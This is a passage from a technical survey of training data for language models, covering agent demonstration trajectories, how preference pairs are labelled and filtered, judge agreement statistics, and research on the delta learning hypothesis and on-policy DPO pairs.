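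The strongest model was again not the best teacher. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the benchmarks, but its student did worst of the five, averaging 11.9 compared with 18.2 for the student of the older GLM-4.7. One possible reason is that OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, so the student would have commands to copy but not the reasoning behind them.

Raoof and colleagues also compared three ways of filtering trajectories, none of which checked whether the agent had completed its task. Keeping only trajectories with at least five turns worked best. The advantage remained when the researchers held the number of tokens equal, so the extra text in longer trajectories does not fully explain it.

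Generating more trajectories for the same tasks stopped helping somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 examples, a clearer limit than for OpenThoughts3. This was partly because one of the four sources, a forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos, had only 997 questions. When a model rewrote these into more than 21,000 versions, performance continued to improve up to 100,000 examples. Similar rewriting had brought no reliable gain at 10,000 examples, so it seems to help by postponing repetition.

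Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on the full dataset averaged 44.8% over seven agent benchmarks. The previous best model trained on open data, Nemotron-Terminal-32B, used 264,000 examples and averaged 40.9%. The new model scored 54.0% on the full SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 41.9% for Nemotron-Terminal, but the two were nearly level on Terminal-Bench, at 26.2% and 25.1%. Nemotron-Terminal was well ahead on a test with medical records, at 62.6% to 47.8%.

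Demonstrations also make reinforcement learning on agent tasks more effective. Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for passing all of a task's tests. Without demonstrations, its average benchmark score rose only from 2.7 to 3.6, presumably because it rarely succeeded and so had little to learn from. After SFT on demonstration trajectories, the same kind of reinforcement learning raised the score from 15.1 to 21.7. The most useful tasks for reinforcement learning were short, self-contained Python problems, even though the benchmarks involve whole projects and many commands.

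*ZGCM-1* reports that agent data does not work well by itself. A model fine-tuned only on trajectories became worse at interacting with its environment, while one also trained on general instruction data performed substantially better as an agent. Agents need to follow constraints and reason through problems, and the general data contains many more examples of both.

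## Who labels comparison data, and how reliable are the labels?

Developers of public datasets have used crowdworkers, website visitors, forum readers and other models to choose the better response in a preference pair. Two judges often disagree about the same pair, and many datasets record only the final verdict.

### Choices in live conversation

For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers chatted with a language model about any task that needed only text (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). At each of the model's turns, the worker picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

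The workers had two kinds of task. In one, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one, which became the rejected response for training. Helpful conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have workers mostly pick the better response. They collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming ones.

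The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose workers for the quality of their writing, expecting that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge well. When they made this selection, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Workers could say how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal.

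Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 examples. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, though they suspect the sample was harder than usual, because their reward model also did worse on it.

The workers did little fact-checking. The researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one hand-written test, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The assistant admits to not knowing and suggests Google in one response, and gives a detailed explanation with the wrong number of electors in the other. The reward model scored the incorrect explanation much higher.

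### Grades and separate labels

With a single label, annotators can't record that one response is more helpful and the other is safer. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car, and one response explains a method while the other suggests calling a locksmith. An annotator can mark the first as more helpful and the second as safer. A developer can then train a reward model on each kind of label and decide how much weight to give each model.

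People originally rated each response in Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nvidia later updated HelpSteer2 with direct preferences between responses, and HelpSteer3 extended these preferences to more tasks and languages.

Grades preserve more information than a choice between two responses, but DPO needs pairs, so a developer has to combine each response's grades to decide which response is preferred. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared mean scores. This is risky if the mean covers all five attributes, because verbosity and complexity describe a response without saying whether it is good. For example, a response with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 1 for complexity and verbosity has a mean of 2.8. A wordier response with 3 for helpfulness and correctness, 4 for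 coherence, 2 for complexity and 4 for verbosity has a mean of 3.2, so it would be preferred even though it is less helpful and less correct.

### Votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie. A 2023 release contains 33,000 of these conversations with their votes. The voters wrote the prompts, so they know what they wanted, while a paid annotator has to guess. But nobody selects or trains the voters, and people who ask about an unfamiliar subject may not notice a wrong answer.

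SHP, from Stanford, has 385,000 pairs of replies, labeled using votes that Reddit readers cast for reasons other than labeling data. Early replies tend to collect more votes because more people see them, so the developers kept a pair only if the reply with more votes was not posted before the other. This makes popularity a better sign of quality. However, *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) warns, in its instructions for a model that predicts these votes, that people often upvote replies for being interesting or entertaining as well as helpful.

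### A model as the judge

Human labels cost far more than model labels, so many developers have switched to model judges. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) note in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* that GPT-4-class models judged both Tülu 3's comparison data and UltraFeedback.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built their dataset in four steps:

1. **Prompts.** They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. These included 20,000 from ShareGPT, 10,000 each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, and all the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.
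2. **Responses.** For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to the seven-billion-parameter Alpaca. The pool had models of several sizes from the same families, so that a family's style would not become a sign of quality.
3. **Scores.** GPT-4 saw all four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had written criteria for every score and had to explain its reasons.
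4. **Critiques.** In separate requests, GPT-4 wrote advice on how to improve each response and gave it an overall score.

Most developers use a reduced version of this dataset. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the developers of the chat model Zephyr used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. The paper also notes that training on these pairs is distillation from stronger models.

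The table shows invented scores for one prompt.

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.50 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |

A is the chosen response, and B, C and D each have a one-in-three chance of being the rejected one. If the draw picks B, the two responses differ by one point on truthfulness and are otherwise equal. If it picks D, the rejected response is bad in every way. Both records look the same to DPO, which receives only the two texts and their order. (How the size of this gap affects training is a question for the next section.)

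The reduction also loses the other five possible pairs, such as C over D, along with the critiques and the reasons for each score. C is as truthful as A but much less helpful, and an A–C pair doesn't show this. Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs across the whole dataset, and the reduced version keeps fewer than one in five of them.

Some of the lost detail is useful. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four scores and another on GPT-4's overall score, adding the same human-labelled datasets to both. The two models predicted human choices about equally well on three datasets. On a fourth, which neither had trained on, the model trained on averaged scores was 65.2% accurate and the other 62.0%. The detail may not fully explain this gap, because GPT-4 gave each overall score without seeing the other responses.

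### How often do judges agree?

Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from other test sets, and compared their verdicts with GPT-4's. Because the judges could declare a tie, random answers would agree only about a third of the time, rather than half the time as with two options. The last column of the table adjusts for chance agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

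| Judges | Agreement | Chance | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers (Bai and colleagues) | about 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Two InstructGPT labellers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Two students (Cui and colleagues) | 54.7–58.1% | 33% | 0.32–0.37 |
| GPT-4 and one student (Cui and colleagues) | 59.1–60.8% | 33% | 0.39–0.41 |
| GPT-4 and the students' majority (Cui and colleagues) | 68.6% | 33% | 0.53 |

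The adjustment is rough, because it assumes that judges use every option equally often. Even so, the students' agreement is probably better than the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, although it looks worse before the adjustment.

GPT-4 agreed with individual students slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. It also matched the majority more often than any student did. Each student agreed with the majority of the other judges, including GPT-4, between 60.3% and 63.3% of the time. Individual judgements are noisy, and a majority vote removes some of that noise, so a consistent judge can match the majority more often than it matches any one person.

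Close agreement on average can hide large errors. The researchers used some of the pairs to compare their own model with rivals, and it won 64.3% of the time by the students' votes and 67.3% by GPT-4's. On prompts from UltraChat, its win rate was 46.3% by the students' votes and 61.0% by GPT-4's, but on Evol-Instruct it was 68.1% by the students' and 57.1% by GPT-4's, so the errors partly cancelled out. Claude 3 Sonnet, judging the same pairs, put the model's overall win rate at 76.1%, so the choice of model judge matters too.

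GPT-4 and the students also differed on reasoning questions, which included coding, maths and logic. GPT-4 declared fewer ties and more losses for the researchers' model. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results closely matched the students' votes. Current models are far better than GPT-4 at maths and coding, so they would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but matters of taste have no correct answer.

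### Whose preferences do the labels record?

Some disagreement comes from differences between people, which most datasets don't record. Each HH-RLHF record contains a chosen and a rejected conversation but nothing about the worker, so a developer can't tell whether another group would have chosen differently. Most of the data came from crowdworkers whom Anthropic recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, all based in the United States. Bai and colleagues had tried workers from other countries, but spot checks found that those workers' data was considerably worse.

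The 2024 dataset PRISM was designed to show these differences. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models, and links each rating to the participant's background and stated views. It includes samples that match the British and American populations on census measures. The ranking of the models depended on who was in the sample, so a developer who recruits different people may train towards a different model's behaviour. PRISM deliberately focuses on values and controversial subjects, where people are most likely to disagree, so its results probably exaggerate how much people would disagree about technical questions, such as how to fix a Python bug.

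Community Alignment, released in 2025, has almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in five countries. In a related survey of about 15,000 people, preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models did. Recruiting a wider range of annotators doesn't solve this problem by itself, because annotators can't show how their values differ if all the responses they choose between express similar values.

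### An audit of five datasets

Djuhera and colleagues tested how much the choice of comparison data matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Tülu 3's demonstrations, then ran DPO separately on each of five public datasets with the same settings. The last two columns show average scores on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, maths and coding.

| Comparison data | Approximate size | Source of the labels | Llama | Qwen |
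|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO, from Tülu 3 | 273,000 pairs | Mostly model judges | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO, a mixture named after a training method | 44,000 pairs | Several earlier datasets | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,700 prompts | People | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 pairs | Bugs added to working code | 50.16 | 58.11 |

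Every dataset raised the average, and TuluDPO raised it most. It was also the best of the five on the other six models tested. For Llama, it raised the score on MATH from 12.1 to 22.7 and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 72.5 to 80.4. It improved knowledge only slightly, raising MMLU from 62.3 to 63.5.

Code-Preference-Pairs barely changed Llama's average score, but it raised the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9 to 70.7 and lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1.

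The audit compares the datasets as released, so it can't show which kind of judge is best. HelpSteer2 has human labels and comes last or nearly last, but TuluDPO is about 25 times its size. A model judge also rated 35% of HelpSteer2's prompts average or worse, compared with less than 25% in each of the other datasets.

### Is disagreement with a reward model a labelling error?

To check the labels, Djuhera and colleagues scored both responses in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. In the four datasets that are not limited to code, the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected response contains a deliberate bug.

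The researchers describe the remaining 20% to 30% as misaligned, but the reward model may be wrong in some of these cases. Suppose that each pair has one better response, that the label is right with probability $p$ and the reward model with probability $q$, and that their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If the labels and the reward model are each right 85% of the time, they agree on about 75% of pairs. They agree about as often if the labels are right 95% of the time and the reward model 78%. When they disagree, the label is wrong about half the time in the first case and about one time in six in the second. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish between the two cases.

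Other results suggest that reward models often make mistakes. Cui and colleagues' best reward model predicted human choices with an average accuracy of 71.0% on four datasets. FsfairX's developers trained it partly on UltraFeedback, which also supplied part of TuluDPO, so it probably agreed with those labels more often than an independent reward model would.

Many pairs may also have no better response. Djuhera and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses in an UltraFeedback pair the same score, and that the reward gaps between paired responses in HelpSteer2 clustered near zero. The label on such a pair is close to arbitrary, and a second judge will often reverse it without either judge being wrong. The researchers compare their agreement rate of about 75% with the 59% to 68% between GPT-4 and people in UltraFeedback, but the UltraFeedback figures count ties and have a lower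 rate of agreement expected by chance.

Removing the disputed pairs produced better models for all five datasets, by 0.5 to 1.5 points for Llama and 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen, even though the filtered datasets were smaller. It also helped with HelpSteer3, by 0.7 and 0.4 points. The disputed pairs therefore seem to do some harm on average, whether because the labels are wrong or because the responses are nearly equal.

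Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, found something similar with a much weaker judge. They trained small models, one with 125 million parameters, on 30% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and had them label the rest. Training larger models on the 30% of these new labels with the highest confidence worked better than training on all the human labels for the same pairs. The small models may have learned the patterns common to the workers' choices without learning all of the noise. However, the researchers ran each experiment once and measured success with a reward model, which may favour the same obvious distinctions that a small model can learn easily.

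The removed labels weren't necessarily errors. If one reader prefers a formal letter and another a warm one, both labels are correct, but a filter based on a single reward model will tend to keep the one that agrees with the model's scores. The audit's 14 tests mostly have fixed answers, so they wouldn't detect the loss of valid preferences. Filtering makes sense for factual questions, maths and code, but for questions of taste or values it may remove the minority views that PRISM was built to record.

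### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues used their annotations to build a new dataset, UltraMix, from the other five. They kept pairs whose prompt was rated good or excellent and not rated "very easy", and whose chosen response got the higher score from the reward model. They then dropped the 25% of these pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses (80% for Code-Preference-Pairs) and removed duplicate prompts.

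This left 170,000 pairs, and Llama trained on them averaged 54.16, barely above TuluDPO's 53.96. The filters had removed too many useful examples, and scores on coding and instruction-following were lower than with TuluDPO. Adding back 17,000 maths and coding pairs raised the average to 55.36. Another 3,000 pairs on factual questions and reasoning, with high-scoring responses but only average prompts, raised it to 56.04. This last gain is surprisingly large for 3,000 pairs, and some of it may be random variation between training runs.

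The final dataset has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and gave a better average on all eight models. For Qwen, the scores were 62.05 with UltraMix and 59.56 with TuluDPO. The researchers also tested parts of the recipe separately on Llama:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 |
| Reward-model filter only | 51.74 |
| Prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 |
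| Prompt quality and task balance, no reward-model filter | 52.86 |
| Full UltraMix recipe | 56.04 |

Filtering the combined data with the reward model alone gave a worse result than using TuluDPO unchanged, although the same filter had improved each dataset separately. Agreement with a reward model is therefore useful for selecting data but works poorly as the only criterion, and the balance of tasks also matters.

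About 81% of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO, so it is largely a cleaned-up version of the best existing dataset. With Llama, UltraMix's biggest gain over TuluDPO was on TruthfulQA, from 56.8 to 63.3. UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from that test, and a few may have ended up in UltraMix. Without TruthfulQA, UltraMix's lead on Llama would shrink from 2.1 points to about 1.7.

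## What makes a pair of answers worth training on?

UltraMix's filters favoured pairs in which the chosen response scored high and also beat the rejected one, so its success doesn't show whether the high score or the difference mattered. Developers have usually assumed that the chosen response must be good, because training makes the model's responses more like it. Geng and colleagues argue that the difference between the two responses can be enough to improve the model, even if it could already write something better than either.

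### The delta learning hypothesis

They write $\mu(x, y)$ for the utility of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, meaning its quality by whatever measure the developer cares about. A pair has a positive delta if $\mu(x, y_c) > \mu(x, y_r)$. The delta learning hypothesis is that there are natural pairs of this kind for which two things are true at once:

- The chosen response is no better than what the model can already do, so SFT on it does harm or at best nothing.
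- Preference training on the pair still improves the model, and takes it beyond $\mu(x, y_c)$.

To test this, Geng and colleagues defined utility as the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
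| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings made the model write fewer headings. DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two made it turn nearly every word into a heading. The DPO loss only rewards moving away from the rejected response and towards the chosen one, with no target of three, so the model kept adding headings past that number.

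A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps explain this. Suppose that the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 10. If one kind of response is 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and another kind is equally common in both, the odds of the first against the second rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Real training stops well before this point, but a small, consistent difference can still become far larger than it was in the data.

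Training on pairs that differ in incidental features of style can be harmful, because DPO can exaggerate those differences. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any consistent difference in their styles, such as longer answers or more headings, will appear throughout the dataset.

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler case, a linear classifier that answers yes or no. A direction $\theta^*$ represents the perfect classifier, and the smaller the angle between another classifier and $\theta^*$, the more accurate that classifier is. Training a student to prefer one teacher's answers to another's moves it, on average, along the difference between their directions, $\theta_c - \theta_r$. If both have length 1, the useful part of this movement is

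$$(\theta_c - \theta_r) \cdot \theta^* = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

where each $\alpha$ is the cosine of the teacher's angle to $\theta^*$. This is positive whenever the preferred teacher is more accurate, however bad both are. For teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines are about 0.59 and 0.31, which leaves 0.28.

The teachers' errors also push the student in useless directions, but with many dimensions these rarely line up with the student's own errors. Above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve a student that is already 80% accurate, provided that training stops before the teachers' errors dominate. The proof draws the teachers at random. Real language models learn from similar web text and may share mistakes, so the result could be weaker for them.

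### Replacing Tülu 3's strong models

Lambert and colleagues built Tülu 3's comparison data in the conventional way. They collected responses to about 271,000 prompts from a pool of models, including strong ones such as Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o scored the responses, and for each prompt the highest-scoring one became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's scoring cost about $10,000.

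They kept the prompts and the SFT model but dropped the strong models and the judge. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. The averages in the table cover 11 tests.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.6 | 66.2 | 7.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.1 | 77.7 | 17.8 | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
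| The same, after DPO on 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| The same, after DPO on Tülu 3's pairs | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

The cheap pairs worked as well as the expensive ones. Calling the 3B model "weak" is slightly misleading, because it scored twice as high as the student on MATH. Pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and 1B are a clearer example. The 3B Llama scored 75.7 on GSM8K, just below the student, and training on these pairs raised the student's score to 81.5.

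Model size was a good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the data with GPT-4o's preferences slightly lowered the average score, to 62.9.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the average gap in GPT-4o's scores grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen responses also helped, but only up to roughly the student's own level, whereas SFT results kept improving with better responses.

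Two pairings made the student worse, one with 72B responses chosen over 32B responses and the other with 72B chosen over 14B. In both cases, the rejected responses were probably much better than anything the student could write, and training lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. A positive delta therefore doesn't guarantee that training on a pair will help.

### Is the chosen response a ceiling?

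Pan and colleagues started with the same model and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They took 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, used a reward model to rank five responses to each, and varied one side of the pair at a time. The SFT model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2. Training with the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected raised the score to 36.5. Using the second-best response as the rejected one, with the same chosen response, lowered the score to 33.6, while using the second-worst as the chosen one, with the worst still rejected, lowered it to 25.8.

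They also tested the quality of the chosen responses separately from the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. Better chosen responses raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same, while a wider gap with the same chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. GSM8K scores varied much less, from 78.6 to 80.8 across all the UltraFeedback pairings, so the result is mostly about how a model judge rates chat responses.

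The experiments support the claim that good chosen responses matter, but not that they limit how good the trained model can become. Pan and colleagues point out that in their formula, DPO reproduces the chosen distribution exactly when $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model. At the values they describe as common, 0.03 to 0.1, the optimum goes well beyond the chosen distribution. Geng and colleagues used chosen responses from a model that scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2 to train a student that scored 36.1.

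The remaining disagreement may come from the range of quality tested. Pan and colleagues' controlled comparison used UltraFeedback's original responses, some from weak 2023 models. Many of the poorer chosen responses were probably below the student's level, where Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters. Both groups found that widening an already large gap helps little.

A rejected response can be worse than is ideal for training. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sorted sampled responses into seven positions by reward and compared the 21 possible pairings. The rejected responses that worked best scored about two standard deviations below the prompt's average reward. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five samples is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 500 is about 3 below. A developer who always rejects the worst sample will therefore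 fall below the best level as the number of samples grows.

### Olmo 3's reasoning pairs

Ettinger and colleagues applied delta learning to Olmo 3's reasoning models. After the SFT stage, further SFT on traces from Qwen3 32B made the model worse. The same kind of trace helped when it was used as the chosen answer in a pair, with the rejected answer written by a much weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B.

There was also a practical reason. Tülu 3's method needs a varied pool of models, but few open models showed their reasoning traces. The developers filtered the chosen responses for unsuitable topics and mentions of other models' identities. They did not filter the rejected responses, because their faults might provide a useful contrast. Training on long traces takes a lot of compute, so the developers first tested mixes of prompts with ordinary short responses, then carried the best three over to the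 long traces.

The table shows some results for the seven-billion-parameter model after each stage.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

DPO raised 11 of the 17 scores reported. It accounted for nearly all the later improvement in coding, but reinforcement learning improved the ability to follow precise instructions far more than DPO did.

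Ettinger and colleagues also found it important to stop DPO early. They trained for one pass over the data and tuned the number of pairs, as they would the learning rate. This makes sense if DPO has no natural stopping point. A developer training a different model may get better results with fewer than the full 200,000 pairs.

Training on answers from a single pair of models doesn't always help much. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) started with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that averaged 38.75% on four tests. Training it on pairs of answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B raised the average by 0.46 points, and pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised it by 0.67.

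### What differs between two reasoning traces?

"Better" could mean several things for a reasoning trace. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish the gap in ability between the models that wrote two traces from the gap in quality between the traces themselves. They trained Nemotron-8B, an Nvidia reasoning model, on pairs of solutions to 16,500 maths problems. The small model s1-3B wrote every rejected solution, and models of up to 49 billion parameters wrote the chosen ones.

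Using stronger models to write the chosen answers barely changed the maths results, but steadily improved results on science and coding, which the training data didn't cover. A model judge also scored the two answers in a pair further apart when the chosen one came from a stronger model. The average gap in step coherence, or whether each step follows from the last, rose from 0.96 on a five-point scale with s1-7B to 2.08 with the largest model.

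Next they tested whether the final answer had to be correct. They had one model write correct and incorrect solutions to 3,500 problems, then tried every combination of correct and incorrect for the chosen and rejected solutions. The student's maths score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the combination, and it rose even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right.

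Lee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. That is plausible for their pairs from different models, but it doesn't easily explain the results for the reversed pairs, since wrong solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average. Some of the gain may come from DPO training on maths traces itself, whichever solution is preferred. However, reversing the pairs removed the benefit in Geng and colleagues' experiment with Llama's own responses. Lee, Zhou and colleagues' study also uses only one student model, trains only on maths, and relies on a model to judge the traces, so its differences of a point or so need to be replicated elsewhere.

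### On-policy pairs

A competing view is that pairs should be on-policy, with responses sampled from the model being trained. DPO changes the probabilities of the particular responses in each pair. If the model would almost never write the rejected response, making that response even less likely may not correct anything the model does.

Lambert and colleagues mixed responses from Tülu 3's own SFT model with responses from other models. In their ablations, this mix worked better than responses from other models alone. They also found that adding new prompts helped more than adding further pairs for the same prompts.

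Pan and colleagues found that the benefit of on-policy data depends on the quality of the chosen responses. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain, and with good chosen responses the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points.

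In another experiment, they kept the chosen responses fixed and had the model generate new rejected responses throughout training. The result was 37.6, close to the 35.8 from plain SFT on the chosen responses. Their mathematics predicts this similarity when $\beta$ is small.

The result also suggests how the two accounts fit together. When the rejected responses come from the current student model, they improve as it does, and the gap between them and the chosen responses closes once the student matches the chosen ones. Responses from a fixed weaker model don't improve, so the gap remains and training can push the student beyond the chosen responses, which may make it better or worse. On-policy pairs are therefore probably safer when the chosen responses are excellent, and fixed pairs are probably more useful when nothing better than the student is available.

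The methods can also be combined. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own (on-policy) responses to those of a related three-billion-parameter model. Its average score rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the model's own responses lowered it to 62.7. For the Olmo 3 models that answer without a reasoning trace, Ettinger and colleagues found that combining pairs labelled by a judge with pairs labelled by model strength worked better than using either kind alone.

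A public dataset of on-policy pairs is on-policy for only one model, so pairs from two outside models are easier to reuse. Geng and colleagues' recipe raised OLMo 2 7B's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, while the comparison data built by the model's own developers raised it to 54.8.

### Repairing the prompts

A bad prompt can spoil a pair before anyone chooses the responses. If a user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to include it, no model can write a good summary, and the choice between two failures means little. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) repeatedly sampled responses to 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts and found that better prompts raised the quality of both the best and the worst responses.

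Their method repairs weak prompts:

1. The model being trained writes two responses, and a reward model scores them.
2. If the lower score falls below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the prompt on seven criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and explains its faults.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt, and the process repeats up to three times.

Llama 3 8B scored 18.8 on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on the repaired data, compared with 11.9 with the original prompts. Filtering the original data instead lowered the score to 9.0. Each repair cost about a quarter of a cent. Human reviewers found that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task.

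Some of this gain depends on using the same reward model to select the prompts and label the pairs. When a different reward model labelled the pairs, the improvement shrank to about two points (from 11.7 to 13.9). When the model generated new pairs over several rounds of training, repairing the prompts added less than one point to its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2.

### The same pair, different models

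In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a pair has no fixed value, because it can help one model and harm another. They measured a pair's influence by comparing its gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights, with the average gradient over a set of held-out pairs. The more closely the two matched, the higher the influence.

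The researchers divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training the model on each. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. The lowest third made the model worse at telling chosen from rejected responses in new pairs, and the highest third led it to overfit to a narrow set of preferences.

This took about ten hours for a one-billion-parameter model, so they developed two faster substitutes. One compares the pair's loss under the current model with its loss under a copy trained on the held-out pairs. The other is the margin in the DPO loss, which measures how strongly the model already favours the chosen response. They kept the pairs that fell in the middle range on both measures.

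Training Llama 3.1 8B on the selected 64% of the data gave a win rate of 87.1% against the SFT model on AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 78.4% for the full data and 83.8% for the same amount selected by an outside reward model. Training on only the discarded pairs gave 61.2%. The selections overlapped more between models of the same family than between families, which supports the idea that a pair's value depends on the model being trained. This also fits Geng and colleagues' finding that how good a chosen response needs to be depends on the student model.

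Afzali and colleagues' weak labellers seem to favour the opposite kind of pair, the obvious one. Their main method keeps every pair but weights it by the small model's confidence. If the labeller's scores for the two responses differ by $m$, the weight is

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(m) - 0.5\big)$$

so a difference of 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.10 and a difference of 1 gives 0.46. A labeller with half a billion parameters agreed with the human labels in HH-RLHF only 63% of the time. Yet a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its weighted labels beat its own SFT version in 75.2% of comparisons, as scored by a reward model, against 72.7% for a model trained on all the human labels.

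The two findings are compatible because a labeller's confidence shows how clear the difference between two answers is, while the DPO margin shows how much of that difference the student has already learned. A pair can be obvious to the labeller and still new to the student. Stronger students have presumably learned more of the obvious differences, and the advantage of weighting did shrink as the students got larger. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the small labeller's unweighted labels did slightly better, at 81.4% compared with 80.6%.

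## How is a generalist mixture put together?

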